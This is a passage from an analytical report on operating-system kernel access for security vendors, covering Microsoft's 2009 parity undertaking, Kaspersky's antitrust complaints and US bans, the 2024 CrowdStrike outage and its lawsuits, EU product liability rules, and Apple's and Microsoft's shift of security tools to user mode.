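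The best evidence for Microsoft's reading is second-hand. David Plummer, a former Windows developer quoted by Computer Weekly, said that sources inside Microsoft had told him the company tried to build an advanced interface for security products like CrowdStrike's, and that the 2009 terms effectively prevented it because the interface might have given Microsoft an unfair advantage. Microsoft could have complied by sharing the interface, so this account makes more sense if Defender was going to stay in the kernel. Microsoft could then have offered rivals the new interface, but could not have forced them to use it while its own product had deeper access.

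Microsoft's main difficulty was probably that the lawful route required it to rebuild Defender before other vendors rebuilt their products, or at least at the same time, and give up the advantages of running in the kernel. If Defender had left the kernel while CrowdStrike and Sophos stayed, it would have had less access than its competitors. If Microsoft had pushed everyone out together, it would have faced the same complaints as in 2006, this time from companies with much more to lose. Customers also expect Windows to run old software for many years, which makes any such change slower than it was for Apple.

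Apple also had more legal freedom. *CrowdStrike Outage Has Roots in Microsoft’s Antitrust Problems*, a commentary sympathetic to Microsoft, suggests that the Mac's market share may have been too small for the Commission to intervene. Microsoft had acknowledged in the 2004 case that it dominated the market for PC operating systems, where its share was above 90%. European law puts special duties on dominant companies, so a cautious lawyer at Microsoft might have advised against closing the kernel even if paragraph 42 allowed it.

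These were good reasons for Microsoft to hesitate, but they were mostly commercial or based on the risk of a new case. Under the 2009 agreement, Microsoft could still close the kernel to its rivals as long as it moved Defender out too.

### What parity leaves to the platform owner

Paragraph 42 is a parity duty, so it covers only the interfaces that Microsoft's own products use. If it had been in force during the 2006 Vista dispute, it would barely have helped Symantec and McAfee, because Microsoft's OneCare lacked intrusion prevention and so used none of the interfaces they wanted.

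Parity works better when the platform owner's product needs much the same access as its rivals' products. If Defender depends on the shared interface, Microsoft cannot make that interface slow or unreliable without harming Defender. But this protects rivals' access only where Defender needs the same access. Sophos says that its file drivers record process activity in more detail than any Windows API currently provides. If Defender can do without that detail, Microsoft can leave it out of a new interface and still treat everyone equally.

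Equal access can also be dangerous, because as long as Defender uses a kernel interface, Microsoft must offer the same interface to security companies that test their updates less carefully. Microsoft can examine their drivers before signing them, but under the clause it cannot reserve the kernel for itself on the ground that its own engineers are more reliable. Ian Brown, a consultant on internet regulation quoted by Computer Weekly, accepted that kernel software on critical systems needs careful testing and control, but objected to letting "OS monopolists" make the final decisions about those controls where they affect competition. The 2009 undertaking left most of those decisions with Microsoft, so long as it applied them to its own products too.

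Someone also has to check that the access is equal. After the court's ruling on the monitoring trustee, the undertaking provided only for a compliance programme run by Microsoft itself. Rivals could do some checking themselves, because Defender runs on their own computers and a skilled engineer can take it apart to see which Windows functions it calls. An outside evaluator promised the same access as an AI company's safety staff would have no such product to take apart, and would mostly have to rely on the company's description of what its staff can see.

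## Kaspersky: a vendor that fought for access and was banned for having it

Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow antivirus company, sided with Microsoft over PatchGuard in 2006. Ten years later it accused Microsoft of using Windows to push rival antivirus products off people's computers, and wanted its own product to run on Windows on fair terms with Microsoft's. Microsoft gave way in August 2017. The next month the US government ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's software, and in 2024 it banned the company from selling antivirus software to anyone in the United States. American officials objected to a Russian company's product having that much access to American computers at all.

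### The complaints against Microsoft

Kaspersky complained first to Russia's Federal Antimonopoly Service (FAS) in November 2016, and told Bekker (*Kaspersky*, 2016) that it was preparing a similar filing for the European Commission. Its main complaint was about how much time security vendors get before each Windows release to check that their products still work on the final version. According to *Microsoft*, FAS Russia's summary of the case, Microsoft cut that time from two months to six days before Windows 10 came out in 2015.

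In June 2017 Kaspersky complained about Microsoft to the European Commission and the German cartel office. In a blog post, *Antitrust* (2017), the company's founder, Eugene Kaspersky, wrote that in many cases Windows marked the Kaspersky product as incompatible during an upgrade, deleted its drivers and turned on Microsoft's Defender. Windows showed a notice for a few seconds, but the disabled product remained in the list of installed programs, so its owner might not notice the change. For three days after a licence expired, Kaspersky also had to ask for renewal through Windows' notification system, which many users ignored.

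Microsoft replied in *Partnering with the AV ecosystem to protect our Windows 10 customers*. Rob Lefferts, a Windows security director, wrote that about 95% of Windows 10 PCs had antivirus software that already worked with the latest update. On the rest, Windows "temporarily disabled some parts" of the software and then prompted the user to install a newer version. Microsoft therefore admitted switching off parts of rival products, and the disagreement was about how often, for how long and why. Lefferts added that vendors could get test versions months ahead. Eugene Kaspersky answered that the final version could differ a lot from those.

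He also conceded that Microsoft applied the same compatibility criteria to every antivirus product, but equal criteria did not help a vendor that had too little time to meet them. The 2009 undertaking obliged Microsoft to document interfaces by the first stable test version, which is little use when a late change to Windows breaks a driver.

FAS saw signs that Microsoft had created special conditions for Defender. It also objected to videos in which Microsoft staff urged people to drop other companies' antivirus software. On 13 June 2017 it issued two warnings telling Microsoft to stop conduct that had "signs of violating" competition law, without finding that Microsoft had broken the law. Microsoft announced its concessions on 9 August in *Evolving our Windows approach to AV, thanks to partner feedback* (2017). Vendors would get more time with final builds and more help with compatibility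 checks, and could send their own renewal notices. When a product expired, Windows would show a notice that stayed on the screen until the user renewed the product or chose Defender or another one.

A Kaspersky executive said the company was "absolutely satisfied", according to TechTarget's *Microsoft antivirus policy changes under Kaspersky pressure*, and *Microsoft Dodges Antitrust Threat With Windows 10 Antivirus Tweaks* (Meyer, 2017) reported that Kaspersky had dropped its complaints. The European complaints were then only two months old and produced no ruling on how much notice a platform owner owes its rivals.

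### The complaint against Apple

Kaspersky's next complaint to FAS, in 2019, was about Safe Kids, an app that lets parents control what their children do on a phone. Such an app has to restrict other apps, which an ordinary iPhone app cannot do. The Moscow Times (2021) reported that Apple had rejected an update to Safe Kids for using "highly intrusive" technology, while launching a similar feature of its own, Screen Time.

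Russia's FAS decided in August 2020 that Apple had abused its dominant position, and fined the company 906 million roubles, about $12 million, in April 2021. FAS ordered Apple to give up its contractual right to reject apps that met all its requirements, and to let makers of parental-control apps distribute them "without losing critical functionality". Apple lost in two courts, according to FAS Russia's *Appeal upheld 906 million RUB fine imposed by FAS against Apple*.

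Apple's defence, quoted in AppleInsider's *Apple fined $12M in Russia over alleged app market abuse*, was that its rules protected children and that Kaspersky had 13 apps in the App Store. The number of apps is a weak defence because the dispute was about what one of them could do. The child-protection argument is stronger, since a tool that can supervise a child's phone can also spy on the child, and Apple had reason to worry about who was writing such tools. But Apple was restricting these tools just as it released its own, and its terms let it refuse an app for any reason, so developers could not tell whether it had acted for privacy or commercial reasons.

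FAS was judging American companies on a Russian company's complaint, which is a reason for some caution about both cases. In the Microsoft case, though, the changes helped every antivirus vendor, and Microsoft's own account supports part of Kaspersky's allegations.

### The removal from US government computers

In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave civilian federal agencies 30 days to find Kaspersky products on their systems, 60 to plan their removal and 90 to begin it. The order, CISA's *BOD 17-01*, did not cover Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. By November about 15% of agencies had reported some trace of the software, according to Fortune's *There's a Lot of Suspect Kaspersky Software on Federal Computers* (2017).

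Jeanette Manfra, a DHS official, gave Congress three reasons: some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, Russian law let the intelligence agencies compel the company's help and intercept traffic on Russian networks, and antivirus software has broad access to any machine it runs on. The third reason applies to every antivirus company, so the case against Kaspersky in particular depended on the other two. In December Congress went further than DHS and barred the whole federal government from using any Kaspersky hardware, software or services.

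Kaspersky sued, arguing that the law banning its products was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without trial, which the US Constitution forbids. In its complaint, Kaspersky Lab (2018) pointed out that DHS officials had told Congress there was no conclusive evidence that the company had ever facilitated a breach of government systems. A federal appeals court ruled against Kaspersky in November 2018. Judge Tatel (2018), in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, called the law "prophylactic, not punitive" and held that Congress did not have to wait for a threat to cause provable harm.

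Experts had told Congress that Russia could use the software to get into federal systems with or without the company's cooperation, so Kaspersky's honesty was largely irrelevant. The company suggested milder measures, such as a ban with an end date or a condition that it stop operating in Russia. Judge Tatel replied that the first would protect federal computers less well and the second would merely replace one burden with another.

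The court was deciding whether Congress had meant to punish Kaspersky, and it made no finding that the company had done anything wrong. It also stressed that the government had stopped only its own use of the software and that everyone else could still buy it.

### The nationwide ban of 2024

The Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's software for American customers in June 2024, after a review that began with a Justice Department referral in 2021. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024), Kaspersky could not sign new contracts with American customers from 20 July or send updates to existing customers from 29 September. It was the first ban of its kind, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers*. Without updates, the software would recognise fewer new threats each week. Holland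 & Knight (2024), a law firm, noted that the government strongly encouraged users to switch.

One of Commerce's concerns was what data Kaspersky's software could collect, though it did not dispute that the software was good at catching malware. Computers that take part in the Kaspersky Security Network send suspicious files and programs to the company for analysis. The software selects them using indicators that Kaspersky writes and can change daily. An indicator normally describes a feature of malware, but Commerce warned that Kaspersky could also use one to search for sensitive information. The software can also gather a machine's network address, location, account names and list of running programs.

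Kaspersky could also alter a customer's machine, because antivirus software regularly accepts new code and malware signatures from its maker. An update could carry malicious code or redirect the customer's data to servers in Russia. Kaspersky could also withhold the signature for a new piece of malware from certain customers, who would then be open to attack and see nothing unusual. Or it could tell Russian hackers which machines ran software with a flaw that it had discovered and nobody had yet fixed.

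Commerce said that Russian law requires companies under Russian jurisdiction to help the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic intelligence agency. A Russian company owned the rights to the software, Eugene Kaspersky lived in Russia, and much of the development took place there. Kaspersky did not dispute that it had to comply with FSB requests.

Commerce emphasized kernel access, writing that antivirus software "necessarily operates at the kernel level". That was an overstatement, since much of an antivirus product can run in user mode. Kernel access also matters less than Commerce implied. It makes the worst abuses easier to commit and harder to detect, but a user-mode program that reads files, uploads samples and installs updates could still do most of what Commerce feared, so moving Kaspersky out of the kernel would not have answered the objection.

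The exemptions fit this reasoning better. Commerce let Kaspersky go on selling threat intelligence, training and advice that was "purely informational or educational". American customers can use these services without giving the company any control over a computer. CISA, the DHS agency responsible for cybersecurity, wrongly says on its website that the 2024 ban has no exceptions.

### Why opening the source code was not enough

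Kaspersky responded to the suspicions of 2017 that October by promising an independent review of its source code and three "transparency centers", in the US, Europe and Asia, where governments and customers could examine the code and its threat-detection rules. It also promised an independent check on how it handled data and rewards of up to $100,000 for finding flaws, Fortune (2017) reported. By 2024 it was processing threat data from North American users in Switzerland.

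During the Commerce review, Kaspersky offered to change its American staffing and operations and to adopt technical safeguards. After the decision, Kaspersky (2024) said it had proposed that a trusted third party verify the security of its products. It also said Commerce had acted on "theoretical concerns" and the geopolitical climate.

A source-code review can establish what one version of a program does, and it would probably catch a crude backdoor. But an engineer can plant a flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake, and the product on a customer's machine changes with every update. Commerce argued that Kaspersky's internal rules on data offered little assurance because the company's leaders could change them at will. It also argued that new staff in America did not help while employees in Russia could still reach the same systems.

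An outside reviewer with enough time and staff could perhaps check each update before Kaspersky released it. But some dangers involve no bad code. The reviewer may not notice if Kaspersky never sends an update, and cannot see what an employee tells the FSB. This was probably the weakest point in Kaspersky's proposals, and the company would have struggled to fix it while it remained under Russian law.

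Commerce's public reasoning also has a weakness. Commerce objected that none of the technical measures was "completely effective", a standard no security company could meet. Its detailed answers to Kaspersky are in an appendix, kept confidential because it contains business information, so outsiders cannot judge whether Commerce fairly considered the best version of the proposal.

### What is known about misuse

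The public evidence shows that Kaspersky could have misused its access and that Russia could have ordered it to, but not that either happened. The public part of the 2024 determination cites Russian cyberattacks in general but no instance of anyone using Kaspersky's software against an American customer.

The most serious allegation is that Russian government hackers used Kaspersky's antivirus software to take classified material from the PC of a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. The Register's *'We've nothing to hide'* (October 2017) described press reports making this allegation. According to the University of Michigan's *Avoid use of Kaspersky software*, the contractor had breached government policy by moving the material to a home computer with Kaspersky software on it. Even if the reports were right, they do not establish whether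 Kaspersky helped the hackers or the hackers exploited its software without its knowledge. Antivirus software also routinely uploads suspicious files, so the transfer of files to Kaspersky would not by itself be evidence of spying.

Other allegations concern the company's relations with the Russian state. Tom's Hardware's *Citing Russia Fears, DHS Bars Federal Use Of Kaspersky Products* mentioned leaked emails said to show that Kaspersky had helped FSB agents carry out raids on suspected hackers. It also mentioned an FBI investigation into the company's intelligence ties, which Kaspersky denied having. Helping with raids suggests a working relationship with the agency that could give Kaspersky orders, but it is not the same as spying on customers.

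A 2017 memo from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, was also cautious. *2017 ODNI Memo on Kaspersky Labs* (Schneier, 2024) links to a heavily redacted copy, and a reader transcribed the legible part below the post. According to that transcription, the office assessed that using Kaspersky's products "risks exposing" networks to Russian intelligence, and added that all antivirus software has "persistent, invasive access" to customers' data. The redacted part may contain more, but the public cannot evaluate it.

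### Who should decide which outsiders to trust

Kaspersky complained that Microsoft treated outside security companies unfairly on Windows. The United States banned Kaspersky's software because it did not trust the company with the access that software had. It did not object to outside antivirus software in general, and told Kaspersky's customers to buy some from another company. Someone can therefore consistently think that Kaspersky was right in 2017 and that the Commerce Department was right in 2024.

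A parity rule does not establish whether a vendor can be trusted. The parity clause in the 2009 undertaking has no test of who owns a vendor or which government can give it orders. Microsoft would also have been a poor judge of this. If it had shut Kaspersky out of Windows in 2017 because of Kaspersky's Russian ties, it would have removed a competitor that was seeking fair treatment from regulators in two jurisdictions, and few people would have believed the stated reason.

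A government is better placed than a company to make this decision because it has less of a commercial motive and can draw on intelligence that a company lacks. But governments favour their own side. The United States can also compel American companies to hand over data, so a Russian or Chinese official could make much the same argument against an American antivirus product. Vetting outside evaluators of AI models would raise the same difficulty if the evaluator and the developer answered to different governments.

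Choosing a vendor from a friendly country does not remove the danger from hackers, either. The Cipher Brief's *Kaspersky ban shows what can happen when antivirus goes bad* pointed out that sophisticated attackers will keep trying to break into other security products to gain the same privileges. Banning Kaspersky stops Russia from giving orders to that one company, but it does not limit what an intruder could do with its replacement's access.

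## The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 and who paid for it

The Commerce Department banned Kaspersky because a vendor under Russian control might deliberately cause harm. A month later, on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, which nobody suspected of bad intent, accidentally caused far more visible damage when its faulty update crashed Windows machines around the world. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled some 7,000 flights.

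### How the update crashed the machines

CrowdStrike's Falcon product installs a program called a sensor on each customer's computer, and part of the sensor is a kernel driver. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating the sensor. CrowdStrike tested new versions, which contain new code, on its own computers before releasing them to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, it sent out small files of patterns that the sensor used to detect suspicious behaviour. It did not release these files in stages, and customers could not hold them back.

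The fault dated from February 2024, when CrowdStrike released a sensor version that could detect attacks abusing named pipes, a Windows mechanism for passing data between programs. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. A pattern could require a particular value in a field or use a wildcard, which accepts anything. CrowdStrike's tests all used a wildcard in the 21st field, as did the four sets of patterns it released in March and April, so the sensor never had to read the missing value and nothing went wrong.

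On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more sets, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's Content Validator, a program that checks pattern files before release, was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values, so it approved the file. The Stack pointed out that CrowdStrike relied on this validator instead of testing the update on real machines. The file went out at 04:09 UTC, just after midnight in New York.

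The driver on each machine loaded the file. The next time Windows notified the driver of communication between programs, the driver looked for a 21st entry in a list of 20. The entries were memory addresses, so the driver treated whatever lay beyond the end of the list as an address and tried to read from it. Microsoft found from the crash reports that the driver had checked that the address was not empty, but the address was invalid. Because the driver ran in the kernel, Windows halted the whole machine.

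Restarting did not help because the sensor had saved the file to disk, and its driver, which loads early in startup, read the file and crashed the machine again. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, after 78 minutes, which protected any machine that connected later. But CrowdStrike acknowledged in *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) that some machines could not stay online long enough to receive the correction. GeekWire reported that the remedy was to start the machine in safe mode, a minimal version of Windows, and delete the file. By 29 July, about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online again.

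Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, less than 1% of the total. Microsoft attributed the wide disruption to CrowdStrike's popularity with companies that run critical services.

### What a different access rule would have changed

CrowdStrike's driver read pattern files in the kernel, the new file went to everyone at once, and nobody had tried it on a real machine first. If any one of these had not been true, there would probably have been no worldwide crash. The amount of harm the crash did then depended on CrowdStrike's large share of important customers.

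A rule that kept outside security software in user mode would have removed the kernel from this list. The same bug would have crashed the sensor but left Windows running, without CrowdStrike's protection until the sensor recovered. CrowdStrike could have achieved this without a complete ban by using Microsoft's split design, keeping a small driver in the kernel and reading the pattern files in user mode. CrowdStrike replied in its root-cause analysis that Windows needed significant work before a robust security product could do without a kernel driver for at least some functions. This supports keeping a driver but doesn't justify having it interpret frequently changing files.

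Bad updates could still have done harm in user mode. A security product that can block programs can block the wrong ones, and if it blocks a hospital's patient-records software, the hospital is not much better off than if its computers had crashed. CrowdStrike lists sudden rises in false detections among the problems that gradual release should catch.

Microsoft could also have made gradual release a condition of kernel access. It already released outside companies' drivers gradually when they chose to distribute them through Windows Update, but CrowdStrike sent its pattern files from its own servers. If CrowdStrike had first sent the faulty file to a few thousand machines and waited an hour, it would almost certainly have seen them crash. Gradual release does make everyone else wait longer for protection against a new attack. CrowdStrike evidently thought the delay tolerable, because it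 later adopted gradual release for pattern files and let customers choose when to install them.

Microsoft's access rule on testing failed in two ways. CrowdStrike put each new sensor version through Microsoft's driver certification, which includes feeding a driver malformed input to see whether it breaks. Certification did not catch the missing value in the February version. It also did not apply to the July file, because the file was, in CrowdStrike's words, "configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver". This was accurate, but the data controlled what the certified driver did in the kernel, so a rule that covers only code lets a vendor change a driver's behaviour every day without another test.

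Microsoft could close that gap by certifying every pattern file, but then it would control how quickly its competitors could respond to an attack. Requiring vendors to test each file themselves, with occasional checks that they do, seems a better compromise.

No access rule would have stopped so many companies from depending on CrowdStrike. Barring outside vendors from Windows altogether might have made the problem worse by leaving customers dependent on Microsoft's Defender. The outage is therefore good evidence for moving complicated work out of the kernel, but weaker evidence for excluding outside vendors, since one trial on a test machine would have prevented it.

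### Delta's lawsuit and the cap in its contract

Arrangements like this one seem to give outside vendors too little reason to be careful. When a vendor's software crashes a machine, people often blame the platform owner, the vendor's contracts limit what it owes, and the vendor's customers bear the remaining loss. Payments after the CrowdStrike outage mostly fit this pattern.

Nobody has a reliable figure for the total loss. Within a week of the crash, Parametrix, a company that models technology outages for insurers, published the most widely quoted estimate. It put the direct losses of America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion, and the company expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that. The estimate came from a model rather than companies' accounts, and it left out smaller companies and the rest of the world.

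Delta, the best-known victim, sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, claiming more than $500 million in out-of-pocket losses. According to ASIS International, a professional association for security managers, Delta estimated that its cancellations had affected about 1.3 million people over five days. Both figures come from Delta, and CrowdStrike has a strong incentive to dispute them.

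CrowdStrike's contract with Delta caps its liability. The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that CrowdStrike's lawyer was confident the judge would either find no merit in the case or limit damages to "single-digit millions of dollars". Under that limit, Delta could recover less than 2% of the loss it alleges.

To get more, Delta needs a claim that the cap does not cover. Its main candidate is gross negligence, an extreme lack of care, because American courts often refuse to let a contract limit liability for it. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. CrowdStrike's own root-cause analysis makes this hard to deny, since any Windows machine that loaded the file and then received the relevant notice would have crashed. But a court could decide that relying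 on a validator that had worked before was only ordinary carelessness.

Delta also accused CrowdStrike of computer trespass, saying it had installed the faulty update without Delta's knowledge or consent, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Delta had agreed to have the sensor on its computers, so the dispute is about how far that permission went. If Delta wins on this point, vendors with privileged access may need clearer consent for automatic updates.

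In May 2025 the judge, Kelly Lee Ellerbe, let both claims proceed. News reports disagreed about who had won: Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* emphasised that Ellerbe had dismissed the product-liability and fraud claims, while AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* reported that most of Delta's claims had survived. Transportation Today overstated the fraud dismissal, because The Star reported that Ellerbe kept a narrower claim that CrowdStrike had falsely promised not to introduce an "unauthorized back door". Both outlets took the ruling to mean that the contract and Georgia law would cap any damages.

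Ellerbe had to assume that Delta's allegations were true and decide only whether they could support a claim, so the ruling did not establish that CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent. CrowdStrike thinks it can still rely on Georgia's economic loss rule, which generally stops one party to a contract from using negligence law to recover purely financial losses from the other. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage* reports CrowdStrike's argument that the negligence claim survived because Delta alleged a special "confidential relationship", which courts rarely find between businesses. The two companies were still exchanging evidence in March 2026, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, the legal note in CrowdStrike's annual report.

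### What CrowdStrike, its insurers and others paid

Passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, so no contractual cap limited their claims. Some brought a class action for negligence and public nuisance, but a federal court in Texas dismissed it in June 2025. In a statement on the ruling, CrowdStrike (2025) explained that the Airline Deregulation Act overrides state-law claims about airline services. Congress wanted to spare airlines from a patchwork of state rules, but here the law also protected their software supplier from passengers' claims. The passengers' appeal was pending in March 2026.

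CrowdStrike's shareholders filed a class action eleven days after the outage, accusing the company and some of its officers of making false or misleading statements. The court dismissed it in January 2026, and the judgment is final because the shareholders did not appeal. Other shareholders sued directors and officers on the company's behalf, and courts paused most of those cases while the class action was under way. Winning any of these cases would not have compensated the customers whose machines crashed.

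CrowdStrike reported outage expenses of $60.1 million in the year to January 2025 and $117.7 million in the following year, after subtracting what it expected from insurers. It reported another $18.1 million for the next quarter. The total of about $196 million is under 4% of Parametrix's estimate of the losses and roughly $23 for each machine that crashed.

Customers seem to have received very little of that money as compensation. CrowdStrike described its settlement offers to customers as "immaterial" and expected insurance to cover all of them. It also offers some customers a warranty that covers certain costs of a breach by attackers, but this may not apply to damage caused by CrowdStrike's own update.

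CrowdStrike also gave customers discounts, free additional products and longer subscriptions, which are not included in the $196 million, and said new sales took longer to complete. But most customers stayed, and any customer backlash did not last long. Annual recurring revenue was $5.5 billion in April 2026, 24% more than a year earlier. 24/7 Wall St., an investment news site, put the company's value at about $235 billion in November 2026 and quoted its chief executive as calling the latest quarter the best in its history.

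Some customers may have recovered more than these figures suggest. In July 2026 a cyber insurer told a federal court in Illinois that it owed United Airlines nothing for the outage because third parties had already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. The insurer has an obvious interest in this claim, but if it is true, others bore United's loss.

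The US government also investigated Delta's handling of the disruption. It closed the investigation in June 2026, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

### What Microsoft bore

Microsoft had not written the faulty driver or sent the update, but much of the public saw only that Windows had stopped working. Intelligent CISO's *CrowdStrike releases preliminary Post Incident Review into global Microsoft outage* named the outage after Microsoft in its headline, although the article described a defect in CrowdStrike's update. Microsoft said this was "not a Microsoft incident", but it sent hundreds of engineers and other experts to help customers, published repair instructions and scripts, and worked with Amazon and Google on the recovery.

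Microsoft did not say what this cost, and the damage to its reputation is even harder to measure. Delta's lawsuit names only CrowdStrike. The platform owner does therefore take blame and do support work after an outsider's mistake, but there is little evidence that it also pays compensation.

The crash also gave Microsoft a chance to win customers from a rival. In its technical article on the crash, Microsoft recommended the security features built into Windows as a way to improve security while reducing cost and complexity.

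Vendors decide how much testing to do, but their incentive to test is the weakest. Extra testing costs CrowdStrike money and delays its updates, while most of the savings from avoiding a crash go to its customers, their customers and Microsoft. Large customers could demand higher liability caps in their contracts, but a cap high enough to cover a loss like Delta's could ruin a small security company, and vendors would raise their prices to insure against it. Requiring vendors to release updates gradually would be cheaper than trying to make them pay for all the damage afterwards.

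### What Europe's new product liability rules change

The European Union has made it easier for some victims to sue. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it does not cover the 2024 outage. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the previous directive, from 1985, treated software as a product. The new one explicitly does, whether the software runs on the customer's device or on the supplier's servers.

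Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that its later updates introduce. CrowdStrike probably could not escape liability by calling its pattern file data instead of code, because the sensor that misread the file was defective software. It also could not rely on a liability cap in its contracts, since the directive forbids contracts from limiting these claims.

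But only individuals can claim under the directive, and they can't claim for purely financial losses such as lost sales, wasted wages or the cost of a cancelled flight. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

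Almost all the losses in the CrowdStrike lawsuits would therefore fall outside the directive. Delta could not bring a claim because it is a company. A stranded passenger could not use the directive to recover the price of a hotel room, though other laws might help. A patient might have a claim if a similar crash shut down a hospital's equipment and the delay caused an injury, but would still have to show that the software caused the harm.

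Microsoft would probably not be liable for a driver like CrowdStrike's. The directive can make a manufacturer responsible for another company's component if the manufacturer authorised integrating it into its product, but the preamble says that merely making integration technically possible is not enough. A platform owner can therefore open its system to outsiders without automatically becoming responsible for their mistakes. It would have a much weaker defence if it chose the outsider's software and built it into its own product.

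The directive also treats AI systems as software. A company that sold a tool for monitoring AI models could be liable if the tool malfunctioned and injured someone. An outside evaluator whose report missed a dangerous fault would be harder to sue under the directive, because it does not count information as a product.

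## How Apple and Microsoft moved security tools out of the kernel

After the CrowdStrike outage, Microsoft started building an interface that would let security products work without their own kernel drivers. Apple had begun the same change on the Mac in 2019. Both companies were replacing raw access with mediated access. Apple set the terms and left developers to adapt. Microsoft sells its own security product and had its 2009 undertaking to consider, so it spent two years consulting its competitors, and it still lets their products run in the kernel.

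### Apple closes the Mac's kernel

A kernel extension is the Mac's counterpart of a Windows kernel driver. With macOS Catalina in 2019, Apple introduced system extensions, which do similar work in user mode. Apple explains that a kernel extension has full access to the operating system, while a system extension gets only the privileges it needs. Elastic's *Mac system extensions for threat detection* describes three kinds of system extension, for network traffic, hardware and endpoint security (antivirus and similar products). Elastic, which makes security software, warned that vendors would have to "toss out their kernel component".

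In March 2020 macOS began warning users that their kernel extensions would not work in a future version. MacRumors' *Apple Begins Warning Users That 'Legacy System Extensions' Won't Work* (2020) reported that Apple had set no final date and that developers were guessing when the change would come. Less than a day after the update that added the warning came out, the antivirus company Malwarebytes said that questions about it made up a significant share of its support cases. The developers guessed the release correctly. According to Apple's *Deprecated Kernel Extensions and System Extension Alternatives*, macOS Big Sur, released that November, does not by default load kernel extensions that use deprecated interfaces.

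Macs can still run some kernel extensions, but Apple requires the user to approve them and restart the machine. On Macs with Apple's own processors, the user must also switch to a weaker startup setting called Reduced Security. Few companies would weaken every laptop they own to install a security product, so in practice Apple has closed the kernel to commercial antivirus software. *Santa leaves the kernel*, a case study by the security company Duo, describes this as "kicking developers out of the kernel".

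### What a Mac security tool can see and block

Security tools on the Mac now use Apple's Endpoint Security framework. A tool subscribes to a list of event types. HackTricks' *macOS System Extensions* sorts these types into file, process, socket and kernel events. Kernel events include the loading of a kernel extension.

macOS only notifies the tool of some events, but for others it pauses the action until the tool responds. When someone opens a program, for example, the kernel holds the launch and sends the tool a description of the program. The tool replies "allow" or "deny" and the kernel enforces the reply, so the tool makes the decision without running any code in the kernel. Each request has a deadline, and macOS shuts down a tool that misses it, which stops a faulty tool from freezing the Mac indefinitely.

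A security tool on macOS can block a program from starting, or from opening, renaming or deleting a file, but it cannot block individual writes to a file that is already open, because macOS only notifies the tool of writes. This matters for ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. If the tool allowed the ransomware to open a file, it can only detect the damage and kill the program, perhaps after a few files are lost.

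The tool also cannot read the kernel's memory to look for a rootkit, or watch any activity for which Apple has not created an event. The socket events cover only connections between programs on the same Mac, so a product that inspects internet traffic also needs a network extension. Plushcap's *macOS vs Windows*, a summary of an Elastic article, describes Apple's framework as simpler than the file drivers on Windows but more limiting for developers.

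Apple's restrictions prevent security tools from inspecting the kernel directly, but this loss is less serious because the same restrictions make it harder for malware to load a kernel extension. An attacker can still enter the kernel by exploiting a flaw in Apple's own code, and the security tool then depends on reports from a kernel that the attacker may control.

### How Apple decides who gets in

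A program needs an entitlement, a permission that Apple grants to a particular developer, before it can use Endpoint Security. SentinelOne, a security company that was among the first to receive one, says developers must ask Apple directly and give good reasons. The program must also come with a provisioning profile, a file that authorises it to use the entitlement, according to an answer in the Apple developer forum thread *macOS 11.x system reported an error when using endpoint security*. macOS had refused to run the program discussed there because its authorisation details did not match.

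SentinelOne defends the restriction, arguing that malware with access to the framework could try to override or bypass the security tool. By contrast, it says, any registered developer could create and distribute kernel extensions. The change was probably less sharp than that, since Apple already required kernel extensions to be signed, according to Duo. Still, Apple now decides what security products can observe and which companies may sell them.

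Security vendors have had less reason to fear this on the Mac than on Windows. Apple builds malware scanning into macOS but does not sell businesses a competitor to CrowdStrike's Falcon. Kaspersky's complaint came after Apple did release a rival feature, Screen Time on the iPhone.

### Microsoft's meeting with vendors and its new partner rules

Microsoft met security vendors and officials from the United States and Europe on 10 September 2024, as it reported in *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024). The participants made no formal decisions, according to TechSpot, but they agreed that Windows customers benefit from a variety of security products. They also discussed what Windows would have to provide before those products could rely less on the kernel.

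In November Microsoft announced the Windows Resiliency Initiative, a programme to make Windows fail less often and recover more easily. It included a way to repair machines remotely, which Microsoft expected would get employees back to work much faster after a widespread fault.

Another part was a stricter version of the Microsoft Virus Initiative, the company's forum for security vendors. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) calls this version MVI 3.0. Members must release updates gradually, starting with small groups of machines (deployment rings) and monitoring the results before going further. SecurityWeek reported that they must also test their incident response plans.

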